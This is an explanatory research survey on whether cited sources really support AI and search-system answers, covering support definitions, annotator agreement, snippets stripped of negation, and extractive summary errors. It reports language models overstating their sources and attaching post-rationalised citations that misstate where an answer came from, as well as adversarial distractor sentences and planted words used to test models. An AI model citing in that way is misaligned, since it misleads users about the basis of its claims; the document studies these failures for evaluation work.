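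Let $s$ be the system's sentence, $c$ its context, which consists of the earlier conversation and the time $t$, and $E(c,s)$ the restated sentence. The system must supply one or more source passages $P$, and the restated sentence must be a clear statement that makes sense by itself. The system's sentence is then attributable to $P$ if a typical reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that

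$$\text{“According to } P,\ E(c,s)\text{”}$$

where the reader interprets $E(c,s)$ as of time $t$. The time matters for a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and true in 2021.

Rashkin and colleagues hid the source until annotators had decided whether they understood the answer. They had found that people who could see the source were too forgiving of unclear answers, because they could use it to fill in what was missing. The annotators then checked whether the source supported all the information in the answer. The researchers suggested that they think like journalists and ask whether the source's author would accept the answer as an accurate account of the source.

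### Matching the subject and the claim

Lamm and colleagues' scheme, QED, divides the judgement about a passage into parts. An annotator picks a single sentence that answers the question once the reader has worked out what its pronouns and similar expressions refer to. The annotator then marks the answer, along with any phrases in the question and the sentence that refer to the same thing. In the stadium example, "university of michigan stadium" in the question matches "Its" in the sentence. Replacing the matched phrases with X leaves two patterns:

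- Question: how many seats in X
- Sentence: X's official capacity is ANSWER

The sentence supports the answer if the phrases really do refer to the same thing and the sentence's pattern entails the question's pattern.

A passage can meet either condition without meeting the other. Suppose a system answers who wrote the novel *Howl's Moving Castle* by citing a sentence that says Miyazaki wrote and directed the film. "Written and directed by" entails "wrote", but the match fails because the sentence is about the film and the question is about the novel. If the system instead names the film's producer, Toshio Suzuki, as the film's writer, the match holds, but producing a film does not entail writing it.

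Lamm and colleagues applied the scheme to about 9,000 examples from Natural Questions. Earlier annotators had marked a passage and a short answer in each example, but Lamm and colleagues found no valid short answer in 10% of the passages. A single sentence could explain the answer in 77% of the remaining examples, but not in the other 23%. One question in the second group was where a television version of *And Then There Were None* was filmed. The passage gives the locations in several sentences: Cornwall for the harbour and beach scenes, a house near London for the mansion, and other places for the kitchen and railway scenes.

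So even if a system always picked the best sentence, highlighting only that sentence would leave out part of the evidence for nearly a quarter of these answers. The share may well be higher for readers who see the sentence by itself, because the 77% includes sentences like "Its official capacity is 107,601", and those readers couldn't tell what "its" refers to. It would also be higher for questions like those in HotpotQA, most of which need two articles.

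### Hard cases

According to NIST, TREC assessors accepted an answer that the document supported even if the document was wrong. Rashkin and colleagues also told annotators to ignore whether the source was trustworthy. Judging support separately from truth is useful because a system that misreads a good source needs a different fix from one that accurately quotes a bad source, and a single label wouldn't distinguish the two failures.

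Support depends on what the source asserts as true. A mistaken history book can support a false answer, but *Fahrenheit 451* can't support an answer about real firemen, because a novelist doesn't assert that the events happened. The phrase "according to" can obscure this difference, since people also use it for what happens in a story.

**Arithmetic.** In Rashkin and colleagues' example, the source gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month the album came out, November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a reader can calculate that he was 25, so the source supports that answer. If the source gave only the years, he could have been 24 or 25, and the source would not support the answer.

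Another of their examples adds up the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, which are 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558. Besides doing the addition, the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions, because the source gives the edition only for the first film. Most readers would probably accept the answer, but a system could remove the doubt by mentioning the cinema versions.

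A passage can report a claim without endorsing it. In one of Dagan and colleagues' texts, "the government claims" that two out of three Americans are fat. Their annotators decided that this entails that two out of three Americans are fat. That fits their definition if readers tend to believe government statistics, but the conclusion depends on the reader's trust in the government. Under the four-step test, the text supports only the answer that the government gives this figure. Rashkin and colleagues' instructions suggest the same conclusion, because they count an answer as not fully attributable if it leaves out important context.

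**Partial support.** In another example from Rashkin and colleagues, the answer is that the New York subway opened in late 1904, but the source gives only the year. They count the whole answer as not attributable. Dagan and colleagues also require the text to entail every part of a statement. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) instead used three labels (full, partial and no support) and gave half a mark for partial support. Their study covered 45 systems' answers to complex questions, with citations for individual sentences.

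The stricter rule suits an answer that makes one claim, because a reader who relies on "late 1904" is relying on the unsupported word "late". For longer answers, the rule loses information. A single label for the answer about low-dose aspirin, for example, would not show that only the starting week needs checking. Labelling each claim separately keeps that information and still allows a yes-or-no judgement.

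Partial support can also result from judging citations one at a time. Systems in Thakur and colleagues' study could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but to save money the judges read only the first. If one passage supports the first half of a sentence and another supports the second half, each gives only partial support, though together they support the whole sentence. Rashkin and colleagues' definition covers this case because it allows a system to supply several passages and bases support on what follows from all of them.

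Whether a passage supports an answer can depend on what the reader already knows. Lamm and colleagues discuss a question about the meaning of "Whiskey in the Jar" by the band Metallica. The retrieved passage describes a traditional Irish song of that name, about a highwayman whose wife or lover betrays him. The passage supports the answer only for readers who know that Metallica recorded a version of this song, because other readers can't tell whether it is about the right song.

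Specialist texts have the same problem on a larger scale. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to set aside any example that needed expert knowledge, such as one about a table of enzymes. A biochemist might well have found that the table settled the question. Whether a passage supports an answer therefore depends on the reader, and an evaluation needs to specify what kind of reader it assumes. For a service that anyone can use, that means readers who know little about the subject, so the system may have to cite a sentence that an expert would not need.

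### Whether people agree

These cases raise an objection to labelling answers as supported or unsupported. If "very likely" has no fixed threshold and readers know different things, support seems to be a matter of degree, and a label may depend as much on the annotator as on the passage. Measurements of agreement between annotators give this objection some weight.

| Study | Whose judgements | What they judged | Agreement |
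|---|---|---|---|
| Dagan and colleagues | Two annotators | Whether a text entails a statement | About 80% |
| Lamm and colleagues | Three annotators, compared in pairs | Whether the passage answers the question, and whether one sentence is enough | 68% to 81% |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Trained annotators, compared in pairs | Whether a source supports everything in a text | 88% to 92% |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Trained annotators and experts | The same | 78% to 86% |
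| Thakur and colleagues | A human judge and the language model GPT-4o | Full, partial or no support | 56% |

The studies used different materials and labels, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. Dagan and colleagues' 80% corresponds to a kappa of 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Part of the disagreement comes from rules the evaluators left open. In Lamm and colleagues' study, one annotator was stricter than the other two about when a single sentence is enough. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, most disagreements between annotators and experts involved vague wording. In one example, the answer was about a charity founded by John Mayer, and the source text mostly called him just "Mayer". The annotators accepted the answer, but the experts were not satisfied that the source was about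 the same person. A rule about using the title or surrounding text could settle many such cases.

The "partial support" label explains much of the low agreement in Thakur and colleagues' study. GPT-4o chose it for 36% of the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, and the human judges for 25%. If the only question is whether the passage fully supports the sentence, their counts imply agreement on about 74% of the pairs. Merging two labels always increases agreement somewhat, but here kappa also rises, from about 0.33 to about 0.47.

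Other disagreements are mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 pairs on which the human judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. Among the pairs whose original judges hadn't seen the model's labels, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the human judge in 31%. These figures cover only disputed cases, so they don't measure how often two people agree in general, but they do show that a human label can be wrong. In one case, the human judge chose "no support" for a sentence giving the ages of two singers when they were dating, although the passage gave the same ages. In another, the human judge chose "full support" for a passage that gave none. Thakur and colleagues suspect that judges sometimes relied on what they already knew.

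Showing judges the model's label before they chose their own increased agreement to 72%. Seeing the label may have helped them notice text they would have missed, but it may also have made them defer to the model. Thakur and colleagues found that judges in this group tended to accept the model's label unless it was obviously wrong.

The distinction between supported and unsupported answers is still useful even though some cases will remain borderline despite clear rules and careful judges. Dagan and colleagues discarded about a third of their examples because annotators disagreed or the label seemed open to dispute. Three research teams later judged parts of the remaining data independently and agreed with the official labels in 91% to 96% of cases. High agreement was to be expected after the disputed examples were removed, but it does mean that about two-thirds of the original examples were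 fairly clear. That share might be lower for the answers that real systems give, because the annotators had tried to avoid vague examples from the start.

The labels also distinguish between systems that should differ in how often the source supports their answers. Rashkin and colleagues compared language models that could read the source document with similar models that saw only the conversation. Among the answers that annotators could understand, the source supported about 88% of those from models that could read it and 22% to 25% of those from models that couldn't. Disagreement between annotators can't explain a gap this large. A difference of two or three percentage points would be harder to interpret, especially if different people had judged each system.

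The 22% to 25% figure also shows that a passage can support an answer the system produced without reading the passage, because support depends only on the passage, the answer and the reader.

Rashkin and colleagues suggest keeping each annotator's judgement of borderline answers. Five annotators judged each of their examples, so researchers could separate the answers on which all five agreed from those on which they disagreed.

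## Ways a highlighted sentence can fail to support the answer

A highlighted sentence may be about another person, a smaller group or a different event, which a reader can catch by comparing it closely with the question. In other cases, the reader has to open the source to see the problem, because the words that change the sentence's meaning are in a heading or a neighbouring sentence that the system left out.

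### Mismatches inside the sentence

A sentence may mention the right people and things but connect them differently from the question. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) gives the example of a system that was asked who developed the central processing unit. It answered "John von Neumann", which matched the dataset's reference answer. In its evidence sentence, von Neumann distributes *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, a paper about an early computer, in June 1945. This doesn't show that he developed the central processing unit, which the sentence doesn't mention.

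In another of their examples, the question is who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*. "Ted Danson" is correct, but in the evidence sentence Danson's character, Michael, only introduces the heroine to a heaven-like utopia that he designed. A reader who has never seen the series would probably guess that Michael is a good character. To catch this kind of error, the reader has to find the words that link the answer to the rest of the sentence and check whether they match the meaning of the question.

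A system can also pick the wrong name from a sentence that contains the answer. When asked who Daryl's brother is in *The Walking Dead*, one system answered "Daryl". The highlighted sentence describes Merle Dixon as a hunter who has "a younger brother, Daryl", so it supports the answer "Merle Dixon". The system chose the name right next to the word "brother". Putting the answer back into the question exposes the mistake, because it would make Daryl his own brother.

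Sometimes the relation is right but the sentence is about the wrong person, object or date. One question in SQuAD 2.0 asks which naval base fell to the Normans, and Chen and colleagues' system answered "Dyrrachium". According to the evidence sentence, Dyrrachium was an important naval base on the Adriatic that "fell again to Byzantine hands". The word "again" suggests that someone else had held the base in between, but the sentence doesn't identify them. Similarly, a city's population in 2011 doesn't answer a question about its population in 2021. The reader has to compare every name, number and date in the question with the sentence, since a single difference can mean that the sentence doesn't support the answer.

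Numbers and qualifiers also have a scope, meaning the group, place or period they apply to, which can differ from the scope of the question. The system that gave 30 as the number of teams in baseball's National League had found the total for two leagues. Percentages are easy to misread in this way. Suppose the question is what share of patients recovered, and the evidence sentence is "Of the patients who completed the treatment, 80% recovered." If 100 patients started and 60 completed it, 48 of those 60 recovered. The share of all patients who recovered could be as low as 48%, depending on how many of the 40 who dropped out also recovered.

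An exception at the end of a sentence can have the same effect. According to one encyclopedia passage, stainless steel replaced nickel in coins in the late 20th century, "except in the United States and Canada". If someone asks what replaced nickel in American coins and the system answers "stainless steel", the highlighted sentence mentions nickel, stainless steel and the United States, but the exception rules the answer out. Readers should look for expressions such as "except", "only" and "of those who", and work out which cases they cover.

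An answer may also claim more than its source supports. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (Li, Li and Wan, 2026) describes a competition on scientific citations that labels this error "Overstate". A separate label, "Topical Match", is for papers that only share the claim's topic. In one example, a paper reports results on selected simulated and real robot tasks, but the claim that cites it extends them to diverse real-world domains and adds the word "consistently".

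Language models that write their own answers have the most freedom to overstate, but a copied span can also overstate. If the source sentence is "The drug may reduce the risk of stroke in people over 65", a system could return "reduce the risk of stroke" as the answer span. The span copies the source's words exactly but leaves out "may" and the age limit. The highlighted sentence helps the reader notice this because it still contains both qualifications. The reader has to check that the source supports every strong word in the answer, and that the answer keeps all of the source's qualifications.

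### Context lost in copying

In October 2021, a Twitter user posted a screenshot of Google's response to the search "had a seizure now what". In the screenshot that Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) reproduce in *NevIR*, a featured snippet from University of Utah Health contains four instructions:

- restrain the person or try to keep them still
- place an object in their mouth
- start CPR or mouth-to-mouth resuscitation before the seizure is over
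- offer food or water "until they are alert again"

The website had listed these as things *not* to do. Weller and colleagues attribute the error to Google missing the negation. The snippet left out the "do not" that applied to the items, so a list of warnings looked like medical advice. The definition of support used here includes the passage's context, so the source supported the opposite of what the snippet appeared to recommend.

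Two of the items still contained clues. One included a bracketed note that putting something in the person's mouth can injure their teeth or jaw, which would be odd in a recommendation. The other, about food and water, makes sense only after "do not", since nobody would feed a person *until* they became alert. A reader with time to think might have noticed, but someone next to a person having a seizure might not. Opening the page and reading the heading or sentence that introduces the list is a more reliable check.

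A condition can be lost in the same way. Suppose the heading "Children under 12" stands above the sentence "Take one tablet a day". If a system answers an adult's question by highlighting only that sentence, it has quoted a real instruction for the wrong patient. Unlike the seizure snippet, this highlight would contain no clue that anything was missing.

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) analyses another Google results page. The extracted answers and an AI-written one were correct but left out the context needed to interpret them, and nothing on the page indicated that anything was missing. The extracted answers also agreed with one another, which gave the searcher even less reason to open the source. Quotations that agree can seem like independent confirmation even if they all omit the same context.

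Birkun and Gautam compared extracts with their source pages more systematically in *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid* (2023). They ran ten searches about bleeding, chest pain, choking, seizures and people who are not breathing. From the featured snippets and the short answers that Google shows under "People Also Ask", a list of related questions, they collected 27 different answers with first-aid advice for adults. Only 3 of the 27 included an explicit instruction to call the emergency services, but 22 of the source articles gave an emergency number. The source articles also generally followed international first-aid guidelines more closely, although many had serious gaps.

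Birkun and Gautam suggest that Google extracts the one quotation that most resembles the search and can't compile a short list of the most important steps from the whole page. The quoted step can still be correct when other steps are left out, but someone who searches for "what to do" about an emergency is likely to assume the answer is sufficient, and the source page doesn't support that assumption.

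### Errors in summaries made of copied sentences

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) measured how often exact copying misleads. The study looked at summaries, not answers to questions, but the systems worked similarly, selecting sentences or parts of sentences from a news article and showing them in their original order. Many people assumed that such summaries would be faithful to their sources because the systems couldn't invent anything.

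The study used 100 English news articles from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories. Sixteen systems summarised each article, which gave 1,600 summaries. The annotators were two of the researchers and two computer science students, who worked on the task for about three months. Two annotators labelled each summary independently, then discussed their differences.

They looked for five types of error. Two involve *coreference*, in which a word such as "she" or "that" refers to something mentioned elsewhere. Two others involve *discourse*, the connections between sentences or parts of sentences, which writers often mark with words like "but" and "also".

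| Error type | What goes wrong | Summaries with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "that" refers to something different in the summary than in the article | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | A word such as "he" has nothing to refer to in the summary, or could refer to several things | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | Text appears next to the wrong neighbour, which suggests a connection that the article doesn't make | 18 (1.1%) |
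| Incomplete discourse | A word such as "but", or a part of a sentence, lacks the neighbouring text it needs | 171 (10.7%) |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression or a very different tone | 79 (4.9%) |

Of the summaries, 484 (30.3%) had at least one of these errors, and some had several. Judgements about misleading information are more subjective, so Zhang and colleagues counted a summary in the last row only if both annotators called it misleading. At least one annotator did so for 149 summaries.

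Several of the examples come from an article about Mount Everest. It begins by explaining that most climbers fail to reach the top but leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind. The next sentence starts with "That's why" and describes an Indian army team's plan to collect some of it. One system copied the sentence about failed climbs and the one about the army team into its summary, but left out the text about rubbish in between, so "That's why" seems to mean that the team is going because most climbers fail.

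Another system put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before the fragment "to clean up the trash", so readers could think that the climbers died while cleaning the mountain. In the article, they died trying to climb it. A third summary began with "But they do leave their trash", without explaining who "they" are or what "but" contrasts with. In an example of the last error type, a summary of a different article could make readers believe that football players and professional wrestlers had won a contest and eaten 13 pounds of steak.

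Of these errors, only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse produce a summary that the article doesn't entail, and they affected at most 81 of the 1,600 summaries (about 5%). Incomplete coreference and incomplete discourse mostly leave the reader unsure what the text means. Highlighting a sentence in its original place avoids much of this uncertainty, but a question-answering system that joins several sentences into an answer can make all five types of error.

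The number of errors depended heavily on how a system selected sentences. The system with the fewest errors copied the first three sentences of the article, which usually belong together. The two with the most errors chose the text that shared the most wording with a human-written summary. They needed that summary in advance, so they weren't practical systems, but they show what happens when a program optimises word overlap alone. They often took text from the middle of the article, where sentences depend more on what comes before.

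Zhang and colleagues also cite two earlier studies of summaries that models wrote in their own words from the same collection of news stories. One found that about 30% of the summaries did not follow from the articles, and the other, using a broader standard, found errors in about 42%. The 30% is the figure to compare with the 5% for copied summaries, so copying did prevent many errors. Current language models may do better than the models in those studies, which date from 2018 and 2021.

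Automatic checks mostly missed the errors in copied summaries. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores from five existing measures with the number of error types that people had found in each summary. The best measure had a correlation of only 0.37, and none of the others exceeded 0.17. Some of these measures compare a summary with its source one sentence at a time, so a copied sentence always matches. The researchers' own measure, which checks for the specific errors, reached 0.54. For example, it checks whether each pronoun refers to the same thing in the summary as in the article.

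### Evidence in another sentence, or nowhere in the passage

Sometimes the highlighted sentence is accurate and clear, but supports the answer only when read with another sentence. One of Chen and colleagues' examples asks who sang "It Must Have Been Love". The system correctly answers "Roxette", and the evidence sentence describes Roxette as a Swedish pop rock duo and names its two members. The song title appears only later in the passage, in a list of hits, so a reader who sees only the highlight has no reason to connect the band with the song.

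Highlighting too little of a passage that supports the answer is the mildest of these failures. No single sentence would be enough here, because the name "Roxette" and the song title are in separate sentences.

Other passages are on topic but contain no evidence for the answer, so reading further doesn't help. Birkun and Gautam excluded 66 of the 98 items that Google returned for their first-aid searches, mainly because the items didn't address the query. For "how to help not breathing", no item was usable. This count somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most of the items came from "People Also Ask", which is supposed to show related questions, and because the researchers also excluded advice that was only for children. Still, a person in an emergency would have had to read past these items to find help.

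Evaluations can miss passages like these when the answer happens to be right. Chen and colleagues examined 300 cases, 100 from each of three datasets, in which a support verifier had apparently made a mistake. In 42 of the cases from TriviaQA, 23 from Natural Questions and 2 from SQuAD 2.0, the verifier had rejected an answer that matched the reference, but the researchers agreed with the rejection because the evidence was inadequate. In another 16, 11 and 4 cases respectively, the missing information was elsewhere in the passage, as in the Roxette example.

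These are shares of the verifier's apparent mistakes, so they don't show how common unsupported answers are overall. The difference between the datasets is still informative. SQuAD 2.0's question writers had the paragraph in front of them. The passages for the other two datasets came from Wikipedia or the web, and some contain the answer string but not the facts the question asks about. Real systems usually have to search for their passages too, so they are closer to TriviaQA than to SQuAD 2.0.

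### Word overlap and answer type

Systems that copy spans make these mistakes because they can find most answers without working out exactly what a sentence means. They can look for a sentence that shares words with the question and contains something of the right type, such as a person's name for a "who" question. In ordinary text, such a sentence usually does contain the answer, so training rewards a system for relying on these two clues.

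Jia and Liang (2017) tested how much systems depended on such clues in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They added one sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph, written so that it resembled the question but didn't answer it. The original answer therefore remained correct. They produced the sentences in four steps:

1. A program changed important words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
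2. It chose a false answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement, "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Paid workers corrected the grammar, and others removed any sentence that was still ungrammatical or that conflicted with the real answer.

This produced up to five versions of the sentence for each question. The main test ran a system on all of them and kept the one that led to the worst answer.

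Jia and Liang tested a system on a paragraph about Super Bowl 50. The question asked for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the system correctly answered John Elway, who is named in the paragraph. They then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the system changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". If the system had highlighted its evidence, it would have highlighted the added sentence, which mentions a quarterback, a number and a bowl game, but the game is a different one, and the number is 37 instead of 38 and refers to a jersey instead of an age.

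Across 16 published systems and 1,000 questions, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 in the main test, which added whichever sentence lowered the score most. Adding one of the sentences at random still reduced the average to about 47. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 in the random version and to 79.5 in the main test. Much of that larger drop came from ordinary slips, because the main test counted the worst result out of up to five attempts.

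The errors support this explanation. Jia and Liang looked closely at four systems, and when one of them changed from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. The systems were misled less often when the question was short. Changing one word removes a larger share of the overlap from a short question than from a long one. The systems also did better when the real passage repeated a phrase from the question word for word. When the researchers instead added a meaningless string of ten words, chosen by trial and error partly from the words of the question, the average score for the four systems fell to 6.7.

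Training on such examples mostly helped with paragraphs altered in the same way. One system's score on the altered paragraphs rose from 34.8 to 70.4 after Jia and Liang retrained it on similar ones. When they moved the added sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers, rather than to compare the added sentence with the question more carefully.

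The scores with the added sentences show that systems could do well on the standard test and still be very poor at telling a supporting sentence from one that merely resembles the question. They don't measure how often the systems failed on ordinary text, because the added sentences are artificial and few real paragraphs contain a near copy of the question with the key words changed.

### Negation and newer models

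Losing a "not" is especially dangerous because it reverses a sentence's meaning while hardly changing its wording. Weller and colleagues tested how well retrievers and similar ranking programs handle such changes, using 2,556 pairs of passages that are almost identical except for a negation. In one pair, stainless steel replaces nickel "except in the United States and Canada" in the first passage and throughout both countries in the second. Workers wrote two questions for each pair, one that only the first passage answers and one that only the second answers.

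A program passes if it ranks the right passage higher for both questions. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, since each ranking has a one-in-two chance of being right. Most programs did worse because they ranked the same passage higher for both questions, which always makes one ranking wrong. The retriever DPR passed on 6.8% of the pairs, and Weller and colleagues found that programs of this kind give the two passages nearly identical vectors. The best program they tested, which reads the question and passage together, passed on 50.6%. Three people who each tried ten pairs got all of them right.

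Two years later, *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer programs, including language models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini that rank a list of passages. These language models did best, with a gain of 20% over earlier approaches, but they still did worse than people. Training on the test's pairs also didn't reliably help programs with questions that exclude something, such as which flowers *besides* tulips grow in the Netherlands, which suggests the programs had learned the patterns of one test more than the general meaning of negation. The models in this study date from early 2025 or before, and more capable ones have since replaced them.

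Newer systems still sometimes cut out necessary context. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (*Who is the Agent to Blame?*, 2026) found this in 3.8% of the snippets that one AI research system extracted from web pages and 6.4% of those from another. When current models quote a source for an answer they have written, the usual fault seems to be that the answer claims more than the quotation supports, as it was for Claude Opus 5 in the test on clinical guidelines. Readers would have to compare the answer with the quotation detail by detail to catch these cases, because checking only that the quotation is on the right subject would miss nearly all of them.

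## Whether the system used the sentence it cites

A cited passage can support an answer even if the system did not use the passage to reach it. A language model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree.

A system's design sometimes determines whether a highlighted sentence can show what the system used to reach its answer. In *Exploration of Closed-Domain Question Answering Explainability Methods With a Sentence-Level Rationale Dataset*, Pirenne, Mokeddem and colleagues got their best results when a separate language model picked the evidence sentences for an existing answer. Because that model didn't produce the answer, its choice can't show what the answering system relied on. Citations written by the answering model itself might show this, but only tests can establish whether they do.

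### Faithful and post-rationalised citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a *faithful* citation. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the practice of giving a language model retrieved documents to answer from. If $A$ is the set of retrieved documents, a citation that links a statement $s$ to a document $a_j$ is faithful when

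1. $a_j$ is in $A$, so the system did retrieve it,
2. $a_j$ supports $s$, and
3. $a_j$ causally affected $s$.

Studies of summaries often call a text "faithful" if it matches its source, but this definition covers only the second condition. A *post-rationalised* citation fails the third condition because the system reached its answer without using the document and attached the citation afterwards.

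In one example, someone asks for the capital of Germany. The system retrieves one document stating that the capital of Germany is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife, and it answers "Berlin". If it took the answer from the first document and cites that document, the citation is faithful. If it produced the answer without using the documents and then found support in the first one, the same citation is correct but post-rationalised. If it produced the answer without using the documents and cites the nightlife document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalised and wrong.

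A reader can catch the third case by opening the document. The first two produce the same output, so neither a reader nor a program that compares the answer with the passage can tell them apart. Researchers therefore have to change what the system reads and see how its answer and citations respond. Wallat and colleagues derive two predictions from their definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or find another basis for it. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

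### Planting words in other passages

Wallat and colleagues tested the second prediction on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They then took a short statement that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words) such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. The added words provide no evidence, so they treated a citation to the altered document as a sign of post-rationalisation.

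| Document that received the words | Questions | Share citing the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| One the model had predicted to be relevant but had not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The paper summarises this as post-rationalisation in "up to 57%" of citations, but that is not a share of the citations the model normally gives. The figure comes from the condition with the most citations to altered documents, and it excludes runs in which the model did not repeat the original statement. The model repeated it in only 63% to 70% of runs. For random documents, the 12% is 116 of the 936 answers that repeated the statement, and the other two percentages appear to be calculated the same way. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so some answers that cited an altered document may have cited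 the right one as well.

The random documents provide a comparison, but the experiment did not test the same documents without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control and repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted four consecutive words from the model's own sentence and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could gain a citation only if another passage lost one.

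In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article was still available.

Planting words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited moved the citation to that passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of statements on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a fourth set, which used other web pages. Without the planted words, the rate is zero because the model receives its original input and gives its original answer.

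The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. All of the answers had cited the passage before it was altered, since Khan and Bhuyan had chosen the passages for that reason. After planting, 79% to 90% of the answers still cited it somewhere. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the planted statement, the rate was 11% to 20%. The 55% for Command R+ has no such control, so it is hard to know how much of it the planted words caused.

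Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two cited about as faithfully as the original model, and the third did slightly worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points or more. The lack of improvement makes sense, because an agent with the right answer and the wrong citation still receives the full reward. However, the agents had to work from five fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for their own.

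A citation that moves to planted words is a poor record of where the answer came from, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan mention that the model may instead have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words were in the passage it cited.

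In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined a model's internal values to find out why matching words attract citations. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the internal values from one run into the other and checked whether this changed how likely the model was to begin a citation.

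Copying the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite depends heavily on whether the document and the question contain the same name. The values at the answer word were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to be if the citation recorded how the model found the answer. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite through a process that runs in parallel with answering. They studied one model in detail, mostly on very short documents, so larger models may work differently.

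### Removing the sentence

A more direct test of use is to delete the evidence sentence and see whether the system still gives the same answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of tests for systems that mark their evidence, give two standard measures. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original answer when it reads the whole text $x$, and let $r$ be the evidence. Then

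$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the evidence. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when the evidence is missing, so a high value suggests that the model relied on it. Sufficiency is how far the probability falls when the model reads *only* the evidence, so despite the name, a low value is better.

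Suppose a system correctly answers that Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel *Howl's Moving Castle* and highlights a sentence that names her as the author. The table gives invented probabilities for the answer "Diana Wynne Jones" in four situations.

| Situation | Whole text | Without the sentence | Sentence alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the sentence | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
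| It also needs a sentence that isn't highlighted | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| It answers from memory | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| It reads the answer, but another sentence also gives it | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The first two rows show why both measures are useful. In the second, deleting the sentence has a large effect on the answer, but the sentence alone isn't enough to produce it. The last two rows show the method's main weakness, since their numbers are almost the same although the model ignores the text in the third row and reads it in the fourth. Good sufficiency means little in the third row because the model would give the same answer with no text at all.

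Removing the cited sentence can also affect a model's output for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) points out that deleting text shortens the input and shifts the position of the words after it. Deleting other text of the same length gives a useful comparison.

DeYoung and colleagues made this kind of comparison on MultiRC, a set of reading questions that need several sentences to answer. They ranked the words in each text by *attention*, the weights a model gives to words as it combines them, and deleted increasing shares of the top-ranked words. The probability of the model's answer fell by 0.036 on average, barely more than the 0.029 for words ranked at random. When they ranked the words with LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by repeatedly altering the text, the probability fell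 by 0.213. Yet the high-attention words matched the evidence people had marked better than LIME's did. A highlight can therefore look right while marking words that had little effect on the answer.

Removal tests on newer systems also show that what a model cites can differ from what affects its output. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly identified both as American and cited exactly the two documents that the HotpotQA dataset lists as evidence. Removing one of them had little effect, but removing any one of seven *uncited* documents changed the answer or the set of citations. This may be because passages about other American filmmakers made "American" a more likely answer.

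*OmniTrace* (2026) compared the passages that a model cites with an equal number that a tracing program identified as influential while the model was writing. For Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the traced passages did 1.7 times as much damage as hiding the cited ones. For another model, though, the quoted passages mattered more than the traced ones.

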